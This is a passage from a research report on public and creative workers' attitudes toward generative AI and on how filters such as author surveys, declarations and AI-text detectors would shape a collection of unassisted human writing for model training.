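These interviews cannot show how common such views are. Taylor and colleagues recruited through Reddit and Twitter and invited people with attitudes "positive or negative", but mainly sceptics replied, and the researchers then chose to focus on the reasons for scepticism. The participants who gave their age were 20 to 33, and ten of the 15 were transgender, non-binary or otherwise gender non-conforming. Taylor and colleagues cite an American survey in which transgender, non-binary and disabled people and women had more negative attitudes to AI than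 other groups. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, about two thirds of the visual artists identified as LGBTQ+. Views of AI that seem to come from being an artist may therefore come partly from belonging to a wider social group, or from the politics common in it.

### Whether money explains refusal

Creative workers also have financial reasons to dislike AI. Of the visual artists, 80% believed they competed with it and 54% said it had reduced their income. Among novelists, 39% had already lost income and 85% expected to earn less. Perhaps creative workers are simply presenting a financial interest as a nobler concern for creativity.

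The creative workers who lose most to AI are not always the least willing to use it. Publishers Weekly reports that 43% of literary translators and 37% of illustrators in the Society of Authors say AI has reduced their earnings. Yet in the society's 2024 survey, 37% of translators had used generative AI in their work, compared with 12% of illustrators.

However, losing income can also force people to use AI. According to downthetubes, publishers and other clients now ask some translators and illustrators to use it, and a translator with few other commissions would find it hard to refuse. Financial pressure can also lead people to avoid AI. Some artists told Jiang and colleagues that clients choose them partly because they do not use it, and others said that conventions ban AI art from their stalls. An illustrator with no objection to AI might therefore avoid it to protect her business. Whether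 professionals use AI is an imperfect sign of what they believe.

People who do not depend on art for a living are a better test, and many of them also object. Only one of the 15 queer artists made a living mainly from art. Fan fiction writers, who generally publish their stories for free, have also protested. *FicSim* (2025) describes their dismay at finding fan fiction in a large web collection that developers use to train AI. Lawyers for Archive of Our Own, a major fan fiction site, argued before the US Copyright Office that fan authors should be able to keep their work out of such collections. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) notes that these authors value the creative process for its own sake, although some accept AI in a limited supporting role.

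Unpaid artists still talk about money, but mostly about other people's income. Several of the queer artists worried that AI would take work from illustrators and actors, and some blamed capitalism more than the technology. These concerns reflect political values rather than financial interest, and they would appear in the artists' writing even if AI never cost them any money.

The novelists' answers about editing also suggest that their objections come more from their view of creativity than from fear of lost income. Software that edits manuscripts threatens editors' income more than novelists', and could save novelists time. Yet 43% of the novelists were extremely negative about it, and many told Collett that they find editing deeply creative.

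The strongest evidence for the economic explanation comes from a survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects payments for British writers. Publishers Weekly reports that they were not necessarily opposed to AI training on their work, provided that they had given permission (91%), received fair compensation (96%) and were credited (87%). Fair contracts might therefore remove much of the anger about training. But permission and credit mattered almost as much to them as payment, and a writer who licenses her old novels for training could still refuse to use AI to write the next one.

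In many cases the two explanations cannot be separated. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) reports a survey of 137 professional fiction writers, who thought generative AI did not serve their reasons for writing and was unethical because developers had used copyrighted books without permission. It also stresses that their careers were already insecure. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022, according to the University of Cambridge, and most novelists rely on side jobs such as copywriting and translation, which AI is reducing. Novelists who earn so little from their books probably do not write mainly for money, but they have little to fall back on when their other work disappears.

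Money seems to matter less in the wider workforce than in creative occupations. Fear of losing a job was not among the leading reasons for avoiding AI at work in Gallup's survey, according to the Los Angeles Times. Economic interest probably explains much of the hostility in creative occupations, but it does not explain why unpaid artists refuse AI or why novelists object to help with editing.

### Threatened workers who use AI anyway

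People who see AI as a threat to their occupation do not always avoid it. The University of Oxford reports that 62% of the journalists surveyed by Thurman and colleagues saw AI as a threat to journalism, while 56% used it professionally at least once a week, so at least 18% did both. This may be because newsrooms have deadlines and a lot of routine text, and journalists may see reporting, rather than typing up interviews, as their real work.

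*Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of earlier research, supports this distinction between central and peripheral tasks. Workers felt that AI threatened their professional identity when they handed over tasks they considered central to it. Others redefined their role and saw AI as a chance to grow. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), engineers who had strong occupational identities but still used AI described losing the sense of authorship and pride that writing code had given them. One wondered whether he could stand behind something AI had made.

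Some people respond to the threat from AI by competing with it. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 people who write for a living and measured separately how far they saw AI as a rival and as a collaborator. Those who saw it as a rival did more to keep up their skills but were less satisfied with their work. Those who saw it as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but their answers suggested that their skills would deteriorate over time. Writers who scored high on both measures reported high productivity while still practising their skills. A writer may therefore see AI as a rival and still use it every day.

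Views of creativity may be partly a response to AI. The share of game industry workers who think generative AI is harming their industry rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. GDC warns that changes to the survey make it difficult to compare years, but the new design alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase. Long-held beliefs about creativity could not by themselves have shifted opinion so quickly.

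Encountering good AI writing may change what writers value. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews with 21 writers who had preferred AI-written passages in a blind comparison. When they learned this, many lost confidence in their own taste and questioned their expertise. They also began to see the purpose of writing less in the quality of the result and more in the process and the writer's intention. A 2026 essay that defends the struggle of writing for its own sake may therefore express a view its author did not hold before chatbots could write well.

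## Attitudes about AI itself

Users and non-users of generative AI differ more in what they think of AI than in political party, religion or personal values. The difference is large when they judge how well a chatbot works and smaller when they judge which uses of AI are acceptable. It is hard to tell whether the two groups differ much in what they expect AI to do to society.

### Benefits, risks and regulation

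In de Winter and colleagues' data, ChatGPT use was more closely linked to finding the chatbot effective than to having few concerns about it. Beliefs about benefits therefore seem to distinguish users from non-users better than beliefs about risks do. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites similar research by Lee and colleagues, in which people who had used ChatGPT tended to recognise its benefits, while people who knew more about it saw greater risks. Someone who uses it a lot and also reads about it may see more benefits and more risks.

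Li and colleagues ran their own survey of perceived risks with 960 Americans in August 2025, but it included too few non-users to be of much use for this comparison. Only 63 respondents (6.6%) had never used a generative AI tool. On a yes-or-no question, a gap between users and non-users of less than about 13 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance. Each respondent also saw just one of 48 versions of the questionnaire, so each version reached only one or two non-users on average.

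The non-users in that sample were probably unusual as well. Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, for a study titled "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes". If 27% of adults have never used AI tools, as Quinnipiac found, a non-user was only about a fifth as likely as a user to be in the sample. The non-users who signed up were presumably more curious about AI than those who didn't.

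The survey is more informative about users. Most respondents knew about failures visible in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but many were unaware of problems in how developers collect and use data. Artists and novelists who refuse AI often object to that data collection in particular. Users and refusers may therefore disagree partly because users are judging the answers, while refusers are judging how the system was made.

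Many users share the public's worries about AI. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about 70% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Since 49% used chatbots, at least 19% of adults both used them and expected their information to become less secure, even if every non-user expected the same. That is nearly four in ten users. By the same calculation, at least about a third of users lacked confidence in the government's regulation.

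In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 whether anyone should build AI with *subjective experience*, meaning AI that can feel and perceive from its own point of view. The American adults resembled the country's population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each respondent saw a random half of the 14 statements about governing such systems and their risks and benefits.

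| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public who agree | AI researchers who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never choose to build it | 41% | 17% |
| Developers should introduce safeguards now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 46% |

The people most familiar with AI were thus much more willing to see it built. But researchers also differ from the public in that their careers depend on AI and they know how it works. Only 6.2% of those who received the invitation took part. Dreksler and colleagues also tested whether AI use predicted the answers, but they treated this analysis as exploratory and left it out of their main discussion. Most researchers still wanted safeguards, so people can favour building AI and still demand caution.

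### Which uses people accept

People find some uses of AI much more acceptable than others. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 100 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

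Each participant saw 12 uses, ticked whichever of five descriptions applied to each, and then rated how acceptable it was. The descriptions were that it is risky, creates benefit, is dishonest, is unnatural and reduces accountability. For the 40 personal uses, such as asking an AI for advice, the averages fit this equation:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability,

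where each quality is the share of participants who ticked it. Take a hypothetical case in which a best man has AI write his wedding speech. Suppose 20% of people call this risky, 50% beneficial, 60% dishonest, 60% unnatural and 30% a loss of accountability. The predicted rating is 3.4, slightly below the neutral point of 4. If the share who see a benefit rises to 80%, the prediction becomes 4.2, although just as many people find the speech dishonest.

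When Eriksson and colleagues predicted the average acceptability of each of the 100 uses from the other 99, the five qualities accounted for 91.4% of the variation. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%. People evidently also care whether a use is honest and natural, whatever its results.

The 91.4% probably overstates how much the qualities shape people's judgments. The same participants ticked the qualities and rated the uses, and someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the people who accepted a use and the people who rejected it, and the figure fell to 46.6%. Both figures also concern differences between uses, so they show which uses the public accepts, not which people accept AI.

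People who accept a use of AI and people who reject it largely agree about which uses are risky. Across the 100 uses, the two sides' ratings correlated at 0.69 for risk, 0.59 for dishonesty, and only 0.20 for benefit. The two sides therefore disagree most about which uses are beneficial. This fits the finding that users stand out in how effective they think ChatGPT is.

Participants with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable overall, but the correlation was modest, at 0.22. Experience accounted for about 5% of the variation in acceptance. Experience of a particular use was somewhat more strongly related to accepting that use. For personal uses, the typical correlation between doing something with AI and finding it acceptable was 0.34. People who had experience of a use also saw more benefit in it and less risk, dishonesty and unnaturalness.

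### When opposition becomes moral

Some opponents of AI would still oppose it even if it turned out to be safe and useful. Psychologists call this *moralization*, which means treating something as right or wrong in itself. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, is the main study of moralized opposition to AI.

In an analysis of 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, headlines about AI used moral language about as much as headlines about genetically modified food and vaccines, two technologies known to face moral opposition. This language surged after ChatGPT's release. The comparison describes how journalists write, which may differ from what their readers believe.

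Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed them, depending on the use. Most opponents gave answers that indicate a moral view. They would still object if the consequences were good, they thought the amount of AI use made no difference to whether it was wrong, and they thought it was wrong everywhere, whatever people in other places believe. The researchers call this last belief universalism, which is unrelated to Schwartz's value of the same name.

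"Most opponents" can still be a small share of the public. If more than half of the people who oppose a use of AI moralize it, the moralizers could be as few as 3% of adults for a use that 6% oppose, and more than 22% for the use that 44% oppose. Michael Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello's supervisor, stresses in his introduction to her essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that people who moralize AI are a minority.

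Chatbots may also provoke less moral opposition than other uses of AI. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses and reported that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded risks and benefits. The fourth use was apparently chatbots. If so, many people who object to chatbots in general could be open to evidence, even if few opponents of AI art are.

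The survey question can also misclassify practical objections as moral ones, because it asks people to imagine that AI is safe and beneficial, and some will not believe it. For example, a translator who is sure that chatbots will always make dangerous mistakes may answer that she would still object, because she cannot take the premise seriously.

### One sentiment or many objections

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that a single trait best explained people's opposition to different uses of AI. They used structural equation models, which explain the correlations between answers by assuming one or more traits that nobody can observe directly. If the trait correlated at 0.7 with opposition to each use, for example, opposition to any two uses should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. If people instead had separate objections, such as opposing AI art because it takes work from illustrators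 and legal AI because it makes mistakes, knowing someone's view of one would be little help in guessing their view of the other.

This is consistent with Eriksson and colleagues, who found very large differences between uses. Almost everyone may rate an AI judge below an AI assistant, but the people who rate the judge lowest may also be the ones who rate the assistant lowest. The single trait behind such a pattern need not be a moral one. A general dislike of AI, or distrust of the companies that sell it, would also make people answer similarly about every use.

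The researchers think moral feelings come first and people find reasons afterwards. They support this by reporting that moralizers usually justified their opposition in practical terms. So in other surveys, such as Pew's, a moral objector may well say she is concerned about privacy or accuracy. But people can have several genuine reasons at once, and holding to a view whatever the benefits can also be well reasoned. A novelist who thinks developers stole her books has no reason to forgive them when she learns that the chatbot works well. In an essay, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that such a moral stance could be reasonable but questions whether it is, given what is known about AI.

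Ethical objections to AI are also not always moralized. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), researchers who write computer programs explained why they had not adopted generative AI. Among the ethical reasons, 25 answers concerned the environment and 24 concerned the practices of AI companies, including how they train their models. Another 13 expressed mistrust of AI systems, and a few mentioned bad code, professional standards or the loss of programming skills. One scientist would use AI only "if I am desperate" because of the environmental harm. That view weighs AI's harms against its benefits, and more efficient or cleaner computing might change it.

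### From moral views to behaviour

The strongest evidence that moralization affects behaviour comes from the last study by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. They invited earlier participants back, one group 75 days after the first survey and the other 573 days after it, to do a grading task in which they stood to gain from using AI. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralization.

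If the decrease compounds, someone one standard deviation above the average would use AI about a third as much as someone one standard deviation below it, since 0.58 × 0.58 is 0.34. The 42% could apply to the amount of use or to its odds. A person who would otherwise use AI half the time would use it 29% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. Either way, the effect is substantial, and a questionnaire rarely predicts behaviour so well after a year and a half. People who agree to return for a second study may be more consistent than those who do not.

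Moral disapproval does not always stop people from using AI. Some students in *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of AI use in academic writing, kept using AI against their own moral beliefs and felt distressed about it. One student whose course banned AI completely kept using it and said the ban only created "moral conflict". Other students did not think their AI use was wrong but still hid it, including one whose instructor allowed AI if students disclosed their prompts.

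*A Costly Co-Pilot?* reports four studies in three countries, in which 1,219 participants compared people who did a task with AI and people who did it without. Participants judged the AI users' moral character to be much lower, which the title attributes to how much effort people seemed to have made. This disapproval is probably common well beyond the people who refuse to use AI. It gives users some reason to deny their use in surveys, so some people who report never using AI may be users. That would make the two groups' attitudes look more similar than they are.

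### Young adults use AI most and expect the most harm

Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years. Young adults were the least optimistic, which is the opposite of what we would expect if using AI made people optimistic about it. People could also answer that the effect would be equally positive and negative, but the table doesn't show that answer. Its last column leaves out those who were not sure.

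| Age | Use chatbots | Negative effect | Positive effect | Not sure | Negative, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 8% | 52% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 12% | 44% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 12% | 43% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 21% | 44% |

Among people with a view on AI's effect on society, adults under 30 are the most pessimistic, and the older age groups are all about equally pessimistic. When people without a view are included, pessimism seems to decline steadily with age, but much of that decline occurs because older people are more often unsure. Adults aged 30 to 49 use chatbots almost as much as those under 30, yet their views resemble those of pensioners, so something other than the amount of use must make the youngest adults more pessimistic.

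Young adults may be pessimistic about AI partly because they expect to bear more of the consequences. Of adults under 30, 37% thought AI would negatively affect them personally, compared with 28–30% of older groups. Young adults' pessimism could also come partly from using AI. One in five adults under 30 said chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 11% of all adults, though a quarter of the younger group said chatbots helped it. If only users answered this question, about 30% of young users think chatbots make them less creative.

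Some young people use AI while expecting it to do harm. Among young people, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to have a negative effect on society, so at least 14% do both, which is about a fifth of young users. At least 61% of young people think AI is advancing too quickly, and by the same calculation, at least 41% of young users do.

Except when adults are compared by age, the groups in Gottfried and colleagues' survey that use chatbots more are less likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society. Upper-income adults use chatbots more than lower-income adults and are less likely to expect a negative effect (33% and 40%). Asian adults use chatbots more than other racial groups, and only 24% expect a negative effect. Men are more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27% and 20%) and less likely to expect a negative effect (36% and 43%).

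Comparisons between age groups can also hide a large gap between users and non-users of the same age. Suppose that in every age group, non-users are 20 percentage points more likely than users to expect a negative effect. To match Pew's figures, 41% of users and 61% of non-users under 30 would have to expect one, compared with 20% of users and 40% of non-users aged 65 and over. Young users would then be about as pessimistic as old non-users.

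In this example, age makes the gap look smaller. The age-adjusted gap is 20 points, a figure invented for illustration. Given the age mix of American adults, the raw gap would be about 16 points, because users include so many pessimistic young people. If users and non-users of the same age held identical views, users as a whole would be about two points more pessimistic than non-users. With a value such as tradition, age would usually make the gap look larger.

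### Whether attitudes drive use

People may avoid AI because they disapprove of it, or they may disapprove of it because they have never found it useful. The grading task supports the first explanation, because Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues measured moralization months before use. But this order does not prove that moral views caused the difference. Someone who ignored chatbots in 2024 might have come to dislike them, scored high on moralization, and then avoided AI in the grading task out of habit. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare people who used AI equally often when first surveyed.

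Eriksson and colleagues offer some evidence for the second explanation, that exposure itself makes people somewhat more accepting. People usually choose whether to ask an AI for personal advice, but they have less choice when a company uses one to answer their complaint. If experience and acceptance were linked only because people choose the uses they approve of, the link should nearly vanish for uses by organisations. Instead, the typical correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for personal uses. The comparison is rough, however, because participants were asked whether they used AI themselves for each personal use, but whether they had direct experience of such a system for each organisational one. People who like AI may also be quicker to notice it or more willing to work where it is common.

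In a further analysis, Eriksson and colleagues attributed 43.9% of the link between experience and acceptance to the five qualities. On this account, people who try a use of AI find it more beneficial and less unnatural than they expected, and then accept it more. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the results would look much the same if people who already accepted a use were more willing to try it.

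National trends cannot settle whether using AI changes people's attitudes toward it. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in about a year, yet Americans did not become noticeably fonder of AI. If starting to use ChatGPT made a person 20 percentage points less likely to expect harm from AI, that 10-point rise in use would lower the national share who expect harm by only two points. A few months of bad news could easily cancel that out, so a real effect might not show up in the polls.

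A better test would be to give a random half of a group of non-users free access to a chatbot and some instruction, then ask everyone about AI six months later. Suppose that 50% of those offered access used it, that 10% of the others started using a chatbot anyway, and that the first group ended up, on average, 5 points less pessimistic than the second. Among people who tried AI because of the offer, the average reduction in pessimism would be 5 / (0.50 − 0.10), or 12.5 points. Researchers would still learn little about refusers, since they would decline the offer.

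The two explanations probably apply to different people. Someone who avoids chatbots because he sees no use for them may change his mind after a few good answers. Someone who thinks AI is morally wrong will rarely try it, and good answers would not address her objection. As some indifferent non-users try AI and keep using it, people who object on principle will make up a growing share of those who still avoid it. The average non-user could then become more hostile to AI even if no one's opinion changed.

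## How unassisted writing is selected and whose views it carries

A developer collecting unassisted writing for a value refresh could keep only texts by authors who never use AI, texts whose authors say they wrote them without it, or texts that a *detector* classifies as human-written. A detector is a program that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text. These three filters select different people's writing and make different mistakes.

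| Filter | What it keeps | What it wrongly drops | What it wrongly keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author never uses AI | All writing by non-users | Everything that users write without AI | Work by users who deny using AI |
| The author declares the text unassisted | Texts with a declaration | Unassisted texts that nobody declared | Texts with a false declaration |
| A detector classes the text as human | Texts that do not resemble AI output | Human texts that do resemble it | Lightly edited texts, and AI's ideas in a person's own words |

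### Using AI and writing with AI

Many people who use AI do not write with it. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 American adult citizens, 31% said they never use AI tools, and 54% said they never use them to help them write. Another 6% were not sure whether they use AI, so at least 17% of adults, or more than a quarter of users, use it but never for writing. Only 16% of adults write with AI at least weekly.

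Even people who write with AI often produce the text themselves. About half of them had used it for research and about half for ideas, while 38% had it write parts of a document. Only 14% had sent whole AI-written documents without editing them, or about 6% of all adults. YouGov found that 54% of adults had not used AI for writing, compared with roughly 70% in the polls described earlier, probably because YouGov asked broadly about help with writing.

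Some people refuse AI for one task and use it for others. In the YouGov survey, 52% would not consider having AI write an email. Since at most 37% of adults never use AI or are unsure whether they do, at least 15% use it but rule it out for emails. They may feel about writing much as people who avoid AI entirely do, but a survey of AI use would count them as users.

Suppose that 100 people publish ten texts each. Thirty-one of them never use AI, and the other 69 write eight of their ten texts without it. The collection contains 310 unassisted texts by non-users and 552 by users. A developer who kept only texts by people who never use AI would discard the 552, almost two thirds of the unassisted writing. A developer who selected individual texts using perfectly accurate declarations or a perfect detector would keep all 862. Non-users would have written 36% of those, slightly more than their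 31% share of the whole collection.

People who never write with AI are still older and poorer than average. They make up 79% of Americans aged 65 and over but 39% of those under 45. By income, they make up 59% of people in households below $50,000 but 44% of those in households above $100,000. The share is almost the same among Democrats (54%) and Republicans (51%).

### Keeping only authors who never use AI

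This filter admits only non-users, so the collection fully reflects any difference between them and users. The developer would have to survey the authors or recruit them, because published text rarely shows whether its author uses generative AI for unrelated tasks, such as finding a recipe.

The wording of the question would then affect who counts as a non-user, as it does in the polls. Some users would deny using AI, especially if the developer paid for their writing. An editor may also run a non-user's article through a chatbot before publishing it.

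### Declarations

The lack of an AI disclosure is not a reliable sign that an article was written without AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) covers 186,000 articles from summer 2025. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 9% of those articles showed signs of AI use. A developer who treated every article without a disclosure as human-written would have included most of that 9%.

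An explicit statement is better evidence, but its reliability depends on the setting. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text, in an online survey of 250 people about drones. They suspected AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and in over 80% on Mechanical Turk, another website for paid tasks. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had. The request may have made little difference, since they suspected few people there of using AI even without it.

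Sometimes a writer's declaration conflicts with a detector's result, and nobody can prove which is right. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that an AI detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

### Who takes the trouble to certify

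Writers who adopt a voluntary label such as "written without AI" are probably more opposed to AI than ordinary non-users are. Getting a label takes effort, and a strict scheme might charge a fee or ask for early drafts. A novelist who believes that AI developers stole his books has much more reason to apply than a gardening blogger who never thought of using AI.

This is an inference, since no study appears to have compared people who certify their work with other people who write without AI. The nearest evidence is *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, for which Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked about 800 people on Prolific whether they used language models to answer open-ended survey questions. Those who never did tended to give authenticity and the validity of the research as their reasons. Xu told Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*,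 that many of these answers had a "moral inflection". But certifying a text takes more commitment than answering a survey question.

Even a modest difference in motivation could have a large effect. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people who write without AI oppose it on principle. If half of these opponents certify their work and one in twenty of the others do, opponents will hold 10 of the 14 certificates, or 71%. Commercial motives would weaken the effect, because an illustrator may want a certificate only to please clients.

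If the developer then measures the updated model's attitude to AI, the result will suffer from *selection on the outcome*, which means choosing a sample by a criterion that depends on what is being measured. A publisher could avoid most of this problem by requiring every author to say whether they used AI, because the gardening blogger would then have to answer too.

### How much new text AI writes

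Two studies from 2026 estimate the AI-written share of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training data. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language pages through Open Pangram, a freely available detector. Visokay and colleagues ran 5.1 million pages in all languages through the same detector, added a second detector for English, and corrected the results for both detectors' errors. For peer reviews, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites a count from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

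| Text | Date | Written or edited by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages of any age | Jul 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English web pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Jul 2026 | 35% | Pew Research Center |
| English-only web pages of any age | Aug 2026 | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Web pages of any age in all languages | Aug 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
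| American newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Peer reviews for ICLR | 2026 | 21% | Abdulhai and colleagues |

The 10% and 33% figures for English pages of any age describe nearly the same thing, and the gap between them is hard to explain. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for AI text that their detector, Open Pangram, missed, but this explains little of the gap. If Open Pangram catches 72% of AI text, as it did in one of the tests Visokay and colleagues report, and wrongly flags 1% of human text, correcting the 10% figure raises it to only about 13%.

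The two teams probably also set the detector differently. Among pages from before ChatGPT, where almost every flag is a false alarm, Bestvater and colleagues flagged about 1%, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English-only pages. A more sensitive setting will also catch more light AI editing. Visokay and colleagues also left out very short pages.

The 35% figure is the most relevant to a value refresh, because the developer wants recent text. It is uncertain, though, because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages may not be typical.

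### Detector errors

The best detectors almost never mistake ordinary English writing by a person for AI text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on about 36,000 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts and caught about 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer, but other tests gave similar results. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022. In a small test for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts.

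Free detectors are less reliable on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in standard tests, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022. It may have been reacting to website templates. It caught only 36% of AI text in languages other than English, compared with 71% for Pangram 4.

The choice of detector therefore strongly affects how much AI text remains in the collection. If AI wrote 35% of the new pages, a detector that catches 97% of the AI pages and never flags a human text would leave a collection that is 1.6% AI text. One that catches 72% and wrongly flags 4.5% of human texts would leave 14%.

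A developer could afford the better result. Desai and colleagues report that Pangram 4.1 costs $376 per thousand documents, while GPT-6.1 Sol, a general language model that does about as well, costs $27. Screening 500 million tokens, the amount of new text that Tice and colleagues used, would cost roughly $190,000 with Pangram or $14,000 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

Human writing that AI has edited is harder to classify. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one of their datasets changed only about 2% of the words. The best model they tested on a smaller sample detected 81% of these edited texts. Pangram labels a text as assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold, so it can label lightly edited text as human.

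These edits can change the opinion a text expresses as well as its grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues asked language models to revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had concluded that perhaps America was not ready for them. A model asked only to correct the grammar removed the "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

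A person can also write every word of a text whose opinions came from AI. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, and Pangram 4.1 correctly classed the prose of 96% of them as human. A columnist who asks a chatbot what to think and then writes the column herself would pass in the same way, and she might honestly declare it unassisted. IdeaLens, a detector designed to identify who came up with the ideas, detected AI's part in 68% of the stories, and the best language model did so in 98%.

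A stricter detector setting removes more assisted text but also more human text. Detectors often label a text "human", "mixed" or "AI". In tests on college admissions essays, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms when only the "AI" label counted as a detection. GPTZero's false alarms became about ten times as common when "mixed" labels and its less confident judgments also counted.

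People whose writing is wrongly excluded as AI-generated may not be a random group. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that GPTZero gave higher AI scores to texts with more academic vocabulary and long words, with correlations of about 0.3. The pattern appeared in texts from 2013–2015 as well as recent ones. If it holds for unassisted writing in general, a strict detection setting would be more likely to exclude a lecturer's formal essay than a casual post about football.

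AI detectors also classify some texts differently. The American newspaper study ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first 500 as human, but only 10 of the second 500 as AI.

Short texts such as comments give a detector less evidence. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six detectors on short written answers from three surveys. The table shows how often the best detector for each survey scored a randomly chosen AI answer higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would achieve 0.50.

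| How AI produced the answers | Best detector's result |
|---|---|
| Wrote them from the question alone | 0.81–0.93 |
| Polished a person's own answer | 0.64–0.74 |
| Imitated a particular person throughout the survey | 0.55–0.68 |

Pangram was not among the six detectors, so the best commercial detectors might do better. Even so, a detector that reliably removes AI-written articles may let many AI-polished comments through.

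### Who publishes

A developer can only collect what people publish, and some people publish far more than others. No survey appears to compare how much users and non-users of AI publish, so their shares of the available text can only be inferred. Older people are the least likely to write with AI, but many probably write little online. Novelists and illustrators publish a lot, and most of those in the surveys described earlier avoid AI for work, although sceptics may have been more willing to take part. People committed to avoiding AI may also write often about their reasons.

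In the example of 100 people, suppose that five of the 31 non-users are committed refusers who publish 50 texts each, while the other 26 publish two each. The refusers would have written 250 of the 854 unassisted texts, or 29%, although they are 5% of the people. If the developer kept only texts by people who never use AI, the refusers would have written 250 of 302, or 83%. The views in a collection of non-users' writing could therefore differ considerably from those of the average non-user.

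Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain AI text, compared with about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, so filtering with a perfect detector would keep about 94% of university and government pages but only about 70% of .com pages. The share of pages with AI text is also higher on sites that other sites rarely link to (27.5%) than on the most prominent ones (11.6%). The rarely linked sites belong mainly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, so filtering moves the collection somewhat towards large institutions.

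### How assisted and unassisted answers differ

Researchers can use surveys to compare assisted and unassisted answers to the same question. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 34% of participants had used language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions, most often for help expressing their thoughts. Zulkey reports that men, Black participants, Republicans, graduates and people new to Prolific were more likely to have done so.

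YouGov's figures on writing with AI show gaps in the same direction for sex, race, party and education, although the gaps by sex and party are small enough to be chance. The gap by race is larger, as 58% of white Americans and 43% of Black Americans never write with AI. Removing assisted answers would therefore make the remaining ones somewhat more typical of white people and of people without a degree.

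Zhang and colleagues compared people's answers to three surveys conducted before ChatGPT's release with language models' answers to the same questions. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. People used more concrete and emotional language, and more often described Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans in dehumanising terms. A collection of unassisted writing should therefore reflect the real range of opinion, including hostile opinions, better than AI-assisted writing does.

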